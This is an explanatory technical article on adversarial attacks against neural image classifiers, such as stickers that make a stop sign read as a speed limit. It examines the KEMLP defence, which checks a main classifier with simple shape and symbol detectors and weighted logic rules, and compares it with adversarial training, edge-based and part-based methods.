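# Correcting a neural classifier's adversarial errors with simple detectors and knowledge rules

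## The problem, and the parts of the proposed remedy

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Today's accurate classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An attacker can often make such a network give a wrong answer by changing the picture in a way that would not mislead a human viewer. One family of defences keeps the network and adds simpler detectors, each for a single property of the object, and written rules that relate those properties to the classes. Road signs are a convenient test case because the law fixes their shapes and symbols.

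For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. A network they had trained on 17 common American signs classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. When they filmed the sign from a moving car, the network made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It always classified the sign correctly when there were no stickers.

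The stickered sign is still an octagon, so a second program that checked only for eight sides might have corrected the network. It may not have needed much correction, since its second choice was "Stop" in 13 of the 15 positions, in one of them with a confidence of 0.31 against 0.37 for the speed limit. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system of roughly this kind, called KEMLP, and digitally pasted the same stickers onto 40 images of stop signs. The network alone recognised 2 of the 40, and adding detectors and rules raised this to 35. The effect is large, but the sample is small and nobody had designed the stickers to fool an octagon detector.

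### Attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within some limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The stop sign above is a targeted case, because the attackers chose the wrong answer in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer.

Finding the alteration is an optimisation problem. Eykholt and colleagues started from many pictures of the sign, some taken at different distances and angles and some cropped, brightened or warped by computer. Their method searches for one pattern that pushes the network towards "Speed Limit 45" on average across these pictures. It keeps the pattern small, confines it to chosen patches of the sign's face, and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They chose the patches by first letting the pattern spread over the whole sign and seeing where the changes were concentrated.

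*Robust Physical-World Attacks* describes a physical attack, which changes an object in the world before the camera photographs it, whereas a digital attack edits the image file. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts another physical attack, in which a network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Its own attack puts a dotted sticker on the camera, so the attacker need not touch the object being photographed.

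The stop-sign result is limited as evidence about real cars. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image by hand. With a rougher, partly random crop, the network gave the wrong answer the attackers had chosen in 70% of cases on average, and some wrong answer in 90%. They also attacked a classifier, which receives a sign already cut out of the scene, rather than an object detector, which has to find the sign first. Another group reported that object detectors of the time withstood these stickers, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method fooled one.

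For digital attacks, researchers usually limit the size of the change to the image, and this limit is called a budget. Each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers between 0 and 255. The L-infinity size of a change is the largest shift in any one of those numbers, so an L-infinity budget of 8 (many papers write this as 8/255) allows every number to change by up to 8. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead, an L2 budget of 0.5 on a 32 by 32 pixel image allows a shift of half the full range in a single number, or a shift of about 2.3 steps out of 255 in each of the 3,072 numbers. Stickers fit neither measure well, since they change a small part of the image a great deal.

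Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its learned parameters, and can compute which changes raise its error fastest. The stickers came from a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, describe two black-box methods. The attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the real model, or can send the real model many queries and use its replies to design the attack. When a system has several parts, the attacker may know some and not others. The white-box attacks on KEMLP assume full knowledge of the main network only.

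Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a specified attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is stated, because it varies with the attack's strength. On German road signs, the plain network of Gürel and colleagues scored 99.38% on clean images, 43.13% under a white-box attack with an L-infinity bound of 8, and 3.63% with a bound of 32.

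The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developers attack the network in its current state, then train it to label the altered images correctly. Gürel and colleagues did this with 40 small attack steps per image. Training against changes of up to 8 raised robust accuracy at that size from 43.13% to 71.76%, but lowered clean accuracy from 99.38% to 93.72%. It also did not protect the network against some other attacks. The adversarially trained network was only 23.56% accurate against the stronger of two settings of an attack that overlays artificial fog, compared with 34.18% for the plain network.

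Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust of 98 models on a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gets 93.6% of clean images right and 75.28% under attack at L-infinity 8. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean images right. ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, is harder. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one leaderboard model gets 79.1% of clean images right and 53.1% under attack, with perturbations half as large.

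### The three parts, and one image on its way through them

The remedy consists of a main classifier, a set of auxiliary detectors and a reasoning layer. The main classifier is an accurate network, and the system is meant to correct the errors it makes under attack. An auxiliary detector is a simpler model that detects one property of the input, such as an octagonal border. Yang and colleagues call their equivalents sensors. The reasoning layer is a probabilistic model that weighs all these outputs by the rules to produce the final answer. To classify 12 kinds of road sign, KEMLP uses one main classifier, 18 auxiliary detectors and 24 rules.

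Suppose the system receives a cropped image of a stop sign with stickers on it. The image goes to the main classifier and to every detector. The classifier labels it "Speed Limit 50". The octagon detector, which processes only the rim of the sign after a conventional image-processing step has isolated it, detects an octagon. The detector for speed-limit borders finds none, and the digit reader finds no 50. These results conflict. The reasoning layer scores each class by adding up the weights of the results and rules that agree with it. The main classifier's result supports "Speed Limit 50", but that label breaks the rule about speed-limit borders. The octagon detector's result supports "Stop". If the detectors together carry more weight than the classifier, the system outputs "Stop".

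The direction of a rule determines which errors it can help correct. The rule "an octagonal sign is a stop sign" helps when the classifier calls the stickered stop sign a speed limit sign. This is a permissive rule, which runs from detector to class, meaning that if the property is present, the class follows. The converse, "a stop sign is an octagon", is the example everyone in this literature uses. It is a preventive rule, which runs from class to detector, meaning that if the class is right, the property must be present. It doesn't help with the stickered sign, because calling an octagon a speed limit sign doesn't break the rule. It does help against the opposite attack, for which Gürel and colleagues give the example of a rectangular speed limit sign that the network classifies as a stop sign. Since the sign is not an octagon, it is probably not a stop sign.

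On an unaltered image, the detectors will mostly agree with the classifier, and the reasoning layer then keeps the classifier's answer. But detectors also make mistakes, and a wrong detector with too much weight can overrule a correct classifier. In one configuration, the complete KEMLP system scored 98.28% on clean images, while its main classifier alone scored 99.38%. The weights therefore have to let the detectors overrule the classifier only when it is under attack, although the system receives no signal that an image has been altered.

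This should be harder to attack than a single network because the attacker must make several models err in ways that are consistent with the rules. Yang and colleagues give an example with a cat detector, an animal detector and the rule that a cat is an animal. An attacker alters a picture with no cat in it until the cat detector reports one. If the animal detector still reports no animal, the rule lowers the probability of "cat", and the attacker has to fool the second detector as well. How much protection this gives depends on whether a single change to the image can fool several models at once. Two networks trained on the same pictures may well share a weakness, in which case the second adds little protection. The argument seems stronger for an octagon detector that never receives the middle of the sign, though an attacker could still alter the rim.

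### How the design differs from its neighbours

An ensemble also combines several models, but it trains them all for the same task and averages their outputs or takes a vote. Its members tend to fail on the same inputs. *Improve and certify ML robustness by integrating exogenous information* (Yang, 2025), a dissertation by the first author on the paper with the cat example, covers both ensembles and the rule-based design. It attributes the spread of adversarial examples between an ensemble's models to the models' smoothness and the similarity of their gradients, which are the directions of change that raise each model's error fastest. It then proposes training methods that make the members differ more. In the rule-based design, the models differ because they answer different questions, and people supply the knowledge of how the answers relate.

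Combinations of same-task models can still be useful. In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, the model that loses the least clean accuracy mixes a robust classifier with a non-robust one, and it scores 4.27 percentage points below the best ordinary model. Auxiliary detectors have to compete with such mixtures as well as with a single hardened network.

In this field, "detector" can also mean a program that flags suspicious inputs. An attack detector like this only raises an alarm, so a car that flags a tampered sign still has to determine whether to brake. An auxiliary detector reports whether the sign has a particular property, which can help correct the wrong label. The two functions overlap, since a conflict between the classifier and the rules also suggests a possible attack.

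Developers can also use rules during training, for instance by penalizing a network whenever its outputs contradict each other. The trained network may have learned the rules, but no separate component checks new images against them. KEMLP instead applies its rules to each image during prediction. It learns from examples how much weight to give each rule, but people write the rules and can read them afterwards.

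### Where the design comes from

Methods for recognising stop signs by colour and shape predate deep learning; Kehtarnavaz, Griswold and Kang published one in 1993. The reasoning layer builds on Markov logic networks, which Richardson and Domingos described in 2006. A Markov logic network attaches a weight to each logical rule, so that a situation that breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible. This suits a setting where rules have exceptions and detectors err, because under strict logic a single false detection of an octagon would determine the conclusion.

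Deng and colleagues brought rules into large-scale image classification in 2014 with label relation graphs, which encode relations between classes, such as that every dog is also an animal. Their work addressed ordinary classification, without an attacker. In 2020, Yang and colleagues addressed attacks with the sensing-reasoning pipeline, which feeds the outputs of several networks into a Markov logic network or a related probabilistic model. They sought to guarantee a limit on how far the final answer can move if an attacker can shift each network's output by a limited amount.

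KEMLP followed in 2021, from a team that again included Ce Zhang and Bo Li. It treats one network as the main classifier, sorts the rules by direction, and examines when a group of weak detectors must improve on that classifier. It also shows how much work the approach takes. Gürel and colleagues used only 12 of the 43 kinds of sign in the German road-sign collection, because telling all 43 apart would have required many more fine-grained detectors and rules. They expect that experts will have to write new rules for each application.

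## What makes a detector weak but robust

An auxiliary detector can be much less accurate than the main classifier and still correct it under attack, provided the attack does not greatly change how often the detector errs. Gürel and colleagues describe each detector by its truth rate and false rate, and compare these rates on clean and attacked images.

### Truth rate and false rate

Both rates are defined for one class at a time. Suppose the class is "stop sign" and the detector checks for an octagon. The permissive rule "an octagonal sign is a stop sign" affects the final answer only when the detector finds an octagon. The preventive rule "a stop sign is an octagon" affects it only when the detector doesn't find one. The truth rate is how often the detector triggers its rule on images where the rule favours the right answer, and the false rate is how often it does so on images where the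 rule favours the wrong one.

| Rule | Truth rate | False rate |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Share of stop signs in which the detector finds an octagon | Share of other signs in which it finds one |
| Preventive | Share of other signs in which the detector finds no octagon | Share of stop signs in which it finds none |

Let y = 1 if the image shows a stop sign and s = 1 if the detector finds an octagon. A permissive rule has truth rate P(s = 1 | y = 1) and false rate P(s = 1 | y = 0). A preventive rule has truth rate P(s = 0 | y = 0) and false rate P(s = 0 | y = 1).

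The two rates need not add up to 100%, because one comes from pictures of stop signs and the other from pictures of other signs. For example, a detector might find an octagon in 60 of 100 stop signs and 2 of 100 other signs. Its truth rate is then 60% and its false rate 2% under the permissive rule, or 98% and 40% under the preventive rule. The difference is 58 points either way. For the main classifier, Gürel and colleagues use plain accuracy as the truth rate and the share of errors as the false rate, so those two add up to 100%.

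The rates also depend on how well the property distinguishes the class from others. Four of KEMLP's 12 kinds of sign have a red ring: the three speed limits and "No Vehicles". With a ring detector that never errs, the preventive rule "a Speed Limit 50 sign has a red ring" has a false rate of zero. But three of the eleven other kinds also have the ring, so if all kinds are equally common, the rule's truth rate is only 8 in 11, or 73%. A permissive rule from the ring to "Speed Limit 50" would have a false rate of 27%, too high for the rule to be much use, and KEMLP's permissive rules for speed limits use the digits instead.

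### Robustness as a small gap

Gürel and colleagues consider a detector robust when each of its rates differs little between clean and attacked images. Three invented detectors, each used with a permissive rule, show how this differs from accuracy.

| Detector | Truth rate, clean / attacked | False rate, clean / attacked | Lowest truth rate minus highest false rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "yes" | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 points |
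| Accurate but fragile | 99% / 10% | 1% / 60% | −50 points |
| Right 70% of the time | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 40 points |

A detector that always outputs "yes" is perfectly robust by this definition but useless, because its output is the same for every image. In addition to a small gap, a detector therefore needs a truth rate higher than its false rate. Gürel and colleagues assume this in the simplest version of their theory.

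The fragile detector works very well on clean images, but under attack it triggers its rule more often when the rule is wrong than when it is right. KEMLP cannot restrict the detector to clean images because it cannot distinguish them from attacked ones.

The third detector would make a poor classifier, but when it outputs "yes", the odds of a stop sign rise by a factor of 70/30, or about 2.3, whether or not someone has attacked the image. The octagon detector that found 60 stop signs and 2 others misses four stop signs in ten, but its "yes" raises the odds by a factor of 30. A detector can therefore be weak because it is often wrong or because it often fails to output "yes", and the second kind of weakness may do little harm.

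Like robust accuracy, the rates on attacked images depend on the attack. The white-box attacks on KEMLP target only the main classifier, so the detectors face changes that weren't designed to fool them. A small gap under those conditions is little evidence of how the detectors would perform if attacked directly. Gürel and colleagues also report only the accuracy of the whole system, not the truth or false rates of individual detectors. The claim that KEMLP's detectors are weak but robust is therefore an inference from the final results and from how the detectors work.

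### How KEMLP builds its detectors

Every detector starts with a step that separates the sign from its background. KEMLP uses GrabCut for this, a program that Rother, Kolmogorov and Blake published in 2004 for cutting objects out of photographs. GrabCut gives each pixel one of two labels, object or background, and searches for the labelling with the lowest total cost. There are two kinds of cost:

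- A pixel costs more if its colour is unusual for the label it has.
- Two neighbouring pixels with different labels add a cost, which is high if their colours are similar and low if they differ.

The cheapest labelling therefore tends to put the boundary where the colour changes abruptly.

To find it, the program builds a graph, which is a network of points and links. Each pixel is a point linked to its neighbours and to two extra points, one for "object" and one for "background". The costs above determine the strength of each link. The program then removes the set of links with the lowest total strength that leaves no path between the two extra points. Each pixel remains connected to one of the extra points, which gives the pixel its label. GrabCut then recalculates which colours are typical of the object and of the background, cuts the graph again, and repeats this until the labels stop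 changing. Usually a person starts the process by drawing a rectangle around the object. Road-sign datasets contain pictures already cropped to the sign, so a fixed rectangle would probably work.

Fourteen of the 18 detectors use only the sign's border. The system removes the background and the face of the sign, and a small neural network then answers a yes-or-no question about the border, such as whether it is octagonal. Eight of these networks serve preventive rules, one for each type of border in the collection. The other six serve permissive rules, for borders that only one kind of sign has.

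The other four detectors work on the symbol, and all are used in permissive rules. For these, the system keeps only the face of the sign, and an edge operator turns it into a line drawing by measuring how sharply brightness changes at each point. The simplest version subtracts each pixel from its neighbour to the right and from its neighbour below. These two differences make up the gradient, whose size is the square root of the sum of their squares. The operator marks an edge wherever that size exceeds a chosen threshold. Three networks then check the drawing for a blank face, an arrow pointing down to the right and an arrow pointing left. A fourth reads the numbers 20, 50 and 120.

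Only the preprocessing is non-neural. The 17 yes-or-no networks have the same basic architecture as the main classifier, and the digit reader is a neural network of another design. They also differ from the main classifier in the part of the image they receive and the task they perform. If an attacker's change gets through the preprocessing, it reaches a network that is probably about as easy to fool as the main one. All 18 networks depend on the same segmentation step.

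Gürel and colleagues train each yes-or-no network to suit its rule. They minimise this loss:

L = a × (average error on positive examples) + b × (average error on negative examples)

The error is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. It is weighted by a for positive examples, which have the property, and by b for negative examples, which lack it. A permissive detector is trained with b much larger than a, so false alarms are penalized much more heavily than misses. With a = 1 and b = 9, for example, an ideally trained network would output "octagon" only if the rim was more than nine times as likely to come from an octagon as from another shape. It would miss some octagons, which lowers the truth rate, but it would seldom trigger the rule by mistake.

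For a preventive detector they make a much larger than b. The network then outputs "no octagon" only when the evidence against an octagon is strong, so it seldom counts against a real stop sign. The price is that some other shapes pass as octagons. (The paper's appendix describes preventive detectors as having a high truth rate and some false rate. It seems to mean how often they find the property where it is present and where it is absent, which does not match the definitions in the main text.)

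Unequal weights shift the balance between the two kinds of error, but they do not make a network robust. A stricter detector may be harder to trigger by mistake, but it is then easier to keep from firing when it should. If KEMLP's detectors are robust, the preprocessing is a more likely reason than the weights.

### Why an outline might survive

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, an influential experiment with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People see a cat, but networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". This suggested an explanation for adversarial examples, because a small change to every pixel can greatly alter texture, which consists of fine local detail, while leaving the outline as it was. The paper also claimed that relying more on shape improves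 robustness. *Shift from Texture bias to Shape bias* (2023) repeats the cat example and presents the hopeful view that this work led to, that shape-biased networks are more robust under a range of attacks.

Suppose an edge detector has a threshold of 100, and a dark pixel of brightness 40 lies next to a light one of brightness 200, a difference of 160. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8 can raise the dark pixel by 8 and lower the light one by 8, which leaves a difference of 144, so the edge is still detected. With a budget of 32, the attacker can reduce the difference to 96, which is below the threshold. Faint edges are easier to remove. A budget of 8 is enough to remove an edge with a difference of 110, or to create one where the difference was 90.

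Bold outlines should therefore withstand small digital changes, but stickers can change a few pixels by almost any amount and so create strong edges of their own. Stickers on the face of the sign affect KEMLP's symbol detectors but not its border detectors.

Gürel and colleagues show one example of each type of attack, with the border and contours that the preprocessing extracted from it. The border and contours remain recognisable, although the main classifier misclassifies the images. These examples are consistent with the argument, but there is only one per attack type, and again the attacks were not aimed at the preprocessing.

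### Networks that prefer shape

*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) tests the idea by attacking a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained to prefer shape. The experiment combined this network with a cache, which stores features from known images so that the system can compare each new image with them. The shape-based features made the cached system considerably more robust to black-box attacks and to grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows part of the system. They did not improve robustness to white-box attacks, with or without the cache.

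More recent evidence is also modest. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) used data from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so pick up contours better than texture. An ordinary image network learned partly from the correct labels and partly by imitating a network trained on event-camera versions of the ImageNet pictures. On pictures like the elephant-skinned cat, the image network's answers moved much closer to people's. It also depended less on colour. In greyscale it got 64.6% of images right, against 62.4% for a network trained in the usual way, but in colour it got 69.7%, against 73.9%.

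Under attack, the new network was more accurate than the usual one. It also beat comparison networks that had learned from teachers without colour, so the loss of colour does not explain the effect. But Kihara and colleagues claim this only for L-infinity budgets up to 1/255, and they did not try larger budgets or the stronger standard attacks. Other tests commonly use 8/255. The preference for edges also had drawbacks. When they cut pictures into squares and shuffled them, the new network's accuracy fell faster than the usual network's as the squares got smaller. Under severe pixelation, the new network lost its advantage and did worse than the usual one.

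Burgert and colleagues argued in 2025 that a network's preference for shape in pictures where shape and texture conflict does not prove that it relies on shape. Given a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, a network can choose "cat" and still use texture in ordinary photographs. An attacker could then exploit the texture as before.

Another approach is to add edge information to the full image. Borji (2022), in *Shape Defense*, gives the network an edge map as an extra image channel, trains the network adversarially, and recomputes the edge map for each new input. *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (2024) adds four edge detectors with learned parameters and reports better accuracy than the original networks under three standard attacks. These networks still receive the full image, so their results provide little evidence about what an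 edge map can do alone, which is all that KEMLP's symbol detectors receive.

### Attacks on edge maps

In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a closer test. They trained networks on edge maps only, with no colour or texture, and attacked the edge extractor and the network together. Bo Li also co-wrote the KEMLP paper.

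Attacking a detector that uses a threshold takes extra work because a threshold is not differentiable. Its output jumps from "no edge" to "edge" and is otherwise constant, so the attacker cannot use its gradient to work out which small changes to the image would help. The usual solution is to replace the threshold with a smooth approximation when computing the attack, then run the altered image through the real system. Without this step, an attack may fail only because it lacks a useful gradient, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

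The first comparison tested three edge extractors on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with an L-infinity budget of 25 out of 255. RCF is a neural network trained to detect edges. Canny, a classic hand-designed method from 1986, blurs the image slightly, computes the gradient, thins each line to its strongest pixels, and applies two thresholds. Pixels above the upper threshold count as edges, and those between the two count only if they connect to a stronger one. Robust Canny, the team's own variant, removes weak noise by setting all small gradients to zero before the thinning.

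| Accuracy | RCF (neural) | Canny | Robust Canny |
|---|---|---|---|
| On clean images | 90.15% | 88.32% | 87.00% |
| After one attack step | 50.07% | 66.98% | 79.03% |
| After 10 steps | 3.37% | 54.07% | 78.53% |
| After 40 steps | 0.18% | 39.99% | 76.75% |

Of the three edge extractors, the sturdier variant of Canny is the least accurate on clean images but loses the least accuracy under attack, which is what "weak but robust" means. The neural edge extractor gives almost no protection, so converting an image to a line drawing is not enough to protect it. The classic Canny method loses more than half its accuracy when the attack takes it into account. Gürel and colleagues call theirs only an edge operator, which leaves open whether it resembles Canny or the sturdier variant.

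Sun and colleagues then compared their edge-based networks with ordinary and adversarially trained ones on five datasets. The images in Fashion MNIST and CelebA (celebrity faces) have clear edges. In the other three datasets, the objects are harder to recognise from a line drawing. On CIFAR-10, a network that used only Robust Canny edges classified 67.85% of images correctly when clean and 36.31% under attack. To recover some clean accuracy, the team added edges from a small neural extractor, and the last three rows of the table use this mixture. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy after 40 attack steps.

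| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, 25 | 92.88% / 0.48% | 86.99% / 72.62% | 87.00% / 76.75% |
| CelebA, 8 | 98.30% / 0.00% | 92.75% / 81.31% | 94.51% / 82.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 91.89% / 0.00% | 76.50% / 44.15% | 79.21% / 33.08% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4 | 58.55% / 0.00% | 48.10% / 22.31% | 48.20% / 19.53% |
| ImageNet, 4 | 76.40% / 0.00% | 55.45% / 30.20% | 64.13% / 22.73% |

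Edge-based defenses do as well as adversarial training or slightly better when the edges are clear, and they don't require training the network on attacked images. Adversarial training is more robust to attacks when the edges are unclear.

The edge-based figures for the harder datasets may also be too high. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 40 attack steps lowered the edge-based network's accuracy from 45.26% to 33.08%, but the adversarially trained network's only from 45.80% to 44.15%. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where the edge-based network fell from 31.23% to 22.73% and the adversarially trained one from 30.48% to 30.20%. With accuracy still dropping this fast, a longer attack would probably lower the edge-based figures further. Robust Canny shows little sign of this on Fashion MNIST.

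Road signs probably belong with the datasets that have clear edges. They are flat, with bold shapes in contrasting colours, and it is easier to tell whether a rim is octagonal than which of ten garments a picture shows. But KEMLP receives images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an edge may depend on very few pixels.

GrabCut relies on differences in colour, so small changes to each pixel should matter little when a red rim stands against the sky. Against a brick wall, the two labellings may score nearly the same, and a small change could tip the result. An early error could also grow, because GrabCut uses its first labelling to estimate the typical colours for the next. These are inferences from how the method works, and Gürel and colleagues report no white-box attack on the segmentation.

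### Classifiers that recognise parts

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, 2022) describes a model in which a neural network marks the parts of an object and a very small classifier names the object from those parts. The two are trained together. On three datasets, this model had higher clean accuracy and robustness than a standard network, with up to 15 points more clean accuracy at the same level of robustness. It also relied less on texture.

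The gain here seems to come from the extra labels, which tell the model where each part is. It cannot come from hand-designed preprocessing, because the part finder is itself a neural network. *Feature Averaging* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation. Training with ordinary labels tends to produce neurons that each respond to a mixture of several features, and an attacker can exploit this by combining features in one image. In its theory and experiments, more detailed labels improve robust classification. If this is right, KEMLP's detectors might gain some robustness just from learning a narrower task, even with the same architecture as the main classifier.

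A system called ROCK is closer to KEMLP because it also applies written knowledge. According to the 2024 survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, ROCK divides the object into parts, scores each part, and then uses commonsense rules to check whether the parts fit together. The survey reports that ROCK's inventors found it much more robust than conventional defences.

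*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) is more cautious about both systems. Their developers tested them only on small datasets whose objects divide easily into parts, because few datasets have part labels. Road signs are a similarly easy case. The paper also points out that one step in ROCK is not differentiable, so the attacks on it may have been too weak and its robustness overestimated. The same concern applies to KEMLP. Gürel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run a standard white-box attack on the whole system because some of its parts are not differentiable.

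## How rules become weighted votes

The reasoning layer receives only the outputs of the main classifier and the detectors, not the image. For a task with two answers, "stop sign" and "other sign", each output is a 1 or a 0. The rules determine whether the layer adds a weight for that output, subtracts it or ignores it. The layer answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero.

### When a rule affects the answer

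In logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. In the permissive rule "an octagonal sign is a stop sign", A is the detector's output and B is the final answer. The preventive rule "a stop sign is an octagon" reverses these roles.

| Detector finds an octagon | Final answer | Permissive rule | Preventive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stop sign | holds | holds |
| Yes | Other sign | **broken** | holds |
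| No | Stop sign | holds | **broken** |
| No | Other sign | holds | holds |

The detector's output is already fixed when the layer chooses an answer, so we should compare the two answers for the same output. If the detector finds an octagon, "other sign" breaks the permissive rule and "stop sign" doesn't, which favours "stop sign". If it finds no octagon, both answers satisfy the rule, so under this rule a missing octagon favours neither answer.

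The preventive rule favours "other sign" when the octagon is missing and otherwise has no effect. Neither rule can favour the opposite answer, however large its weight. The main classifier has a simpler rule, that the final answer equals its output, so this rule always favours one of the two answers.

### From rules to a score

Gürel and colleagues combine the rules in a factor graph, a diagram of a probability model with a node for each variable and a node, called a factor, for each rule. Lines connect each factor to the variables in its rule. In KEMLP, every factor connects the final answer to one model's output, so the graph is a star with the final answer at its centre.

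Call the final answer o, with o = 1 for "stop sign" and o = 0 for "other sign". Each factor has a function f(o), which is 1 if the answer satisfies the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The probability of an answer is then

P(o) = (1/Z) × exp(b_o + w_main f_main(o) + sum of w_i f_i(o) + sum of w_j f_j(o))

The index i runs over the permissive detectors and j over the preventive ones. Each w is a weight, and b_o is a bias, which can make one answer more probable than the other before any output is counted. Z is the sum of the exponentials for both answers, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The model is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is a sum of weights, apart from the constant Z. If a rule has a weight of 2.0, satisfying it makes an answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as breaking it would.

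Yang and colleagues give a negative weight to breaking their rule about cats and animals. This is equivalent to giving a positive weight to satisfying it, because the two versions differ by a constant that Z cancels.

With two answers, the formula reduces to a single number. Dividing P(1) by P(0) removes Z, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two sums in the exponent. Each model contributes its weight times f(1) − f(0):

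- For the main classifier, the difference is +1 if its output s_main is 1 and −1 if it is 0. This equals 2s_main − 1.
- For a permissive detector, it is 1 if the detector finds the property and 0 otherwise, which is just s_i.
- For a preventive detector, it is 0 if the detector finds the property and −1 otherwise, or −(1 − s_j).

With b = b_1 − b_0, the score for "stop sign" is therefore

score = b + w_main(2s_main − 1) + sum of w_i s_i − sum of w_j(1 − s_j)

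and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

P(stop sign) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half. The main classifier affects the score more than a detector of equal weight, because changing the classifier's output moves the score by twice that weight, while changing the detector's output moves it by the weight once.

### A stop sign with two octagon detectors

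KEMLP has two separate networks for detecting octagons, one for the permissive rule and one for the preventive rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main classifier has a weight of 1.5, the permissive detector 2.0 and the preventive detector 1.8, and that the bias is 0. The three outputs can combine in eight ways.

| Main classifier | Permissive detector | Preventive detector | Score | P(stop sign) |
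|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Octagon | Octagon | +3.5 | 0.97 |
| Stop | Octagon | None | +1.7 | 0.85 |
| Stop | None | Octagon | +1.5 | 0.82 |
| Stop | None | None | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Other | Octagon | Octagon | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| Other | Octagon | None | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Other | None | Octagon | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Other | None | None | −3.3 | 0.04 |

If an attacker fools only the main classifier into missing a real stop sign, the score is −1.5 + 2.0 = +0.5. The system corrects the error and outputs "stop sign" with a probability of 0.62. The preventive detector adds nothing to the score, and the correction works only because 2.0 is more than 1.5.

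If the attacker fools both octagon detectors as well, the score is −1.5 − 1.8 = −3.3 and the probability drops to 0.04. The main classifier alone would have given 0.18, so the fooled detectors make the system more confident in the wrong answer. With these weights, fooling the main classifier and either one of the detectors is enough to produce the wrong answer.

In the opposite attack, the main classifier outputs "stop sign" for some other sign, and neither detector finds an octagon. The score is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, or a probability of 0.43, so the system narrowly corrects this error too. But a real, unaltered stop sign gives the same three outputs if the segmentation step loses the sign's rim, and the layer then overrides the classifier's correct output.

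### With twelve kinds of sign

Gürel and colleagues give the formula for two answers and call the extension to more simple. The natural extension gives each class its own score. In KEMLP, each of the 12 kinds of sign has exactly one permissive and one preventive rule. A class gains the main classifier's weight if the classifier outputs it, gains its permissive weight if its distinguishing property is present, and loses its preventive weight if its required border is missing.

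In the stickered stop sign example, the classifier outputs "Speed Limit 50", the detectors make no errors, and the same invented weights apply to every class. "Stop" scores 2.0 because the sign is an octagon. "Speed Limit 50" scores 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 because the classifier's output supports it but the sign has no red ring. The other ten classes each score −1.8. The layer converts these scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all twelve exponentials, which gives 0.76 for "Stop" and 0.08 for "Speed Limit 50".

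The correction is stronger than in the two-class version, where the probability was 0.62, because the wrong label now breaks a rule of its own. Even if the permissive octagon detector found nothing, "Stop" would score 0, still slightly higher than "Speed Limit 50".

### Learning the weights

Gürel and colleagues train the main classifier and the detectors on images. They use these models' outputs to fit the weights of the reasoning layer by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise the sum of −log P(correct label) over the training examples, using gradient descent with 4,000 steps of 50 examples each.

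For two classes this amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the outputs of the models as its inputs. Let y be 1 for a stop sign and 0 for another sign, and let p be the probability that the layer gives to "stop sign". Each step then changes the weights in proportion to the error, y − p:

- w_main changes by (y − p)(2s_main − 1) times the step size.
- A permissive weight changes by (y − p)s_i times the step size.
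- A preventive weight changes by −(y − p)(1 − s_j) times the step size.

In the example with the fooled main classifier, y is 1 and p is 0.62, so the error is 0.38. With the KEMLP paper's step size of 0.1, a step on that example alone would lower the main classifier's weight by 0.038 and raise the permissive weight by the same amount. The preventive weight would not change, since its rule had no effect on the answer.

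The best weights can also be calculated directly if the classes are equally common and the models err independently given the true class. The evidence from each output is then the logarithm of how many times as often that output occurs with stop signs as with other signs. For a main classifier with accuracy a on both classes, the weight is ln(a / (1 − a)). At 99.38%, the plain network's clean accuracy in KEMLP, the weight is 5.1.

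The octagon detector finds an octagon in 60 of 100 stop signs and 2 of 100 other signs. When it finds one, the evidence is ln(60/2) = +3.4. When it finds none, the evidence is ln(40/98) = −0.9. The score formula reproduces both numbers with a weight of 4.3 and a contribution of −0.9 to the bias.

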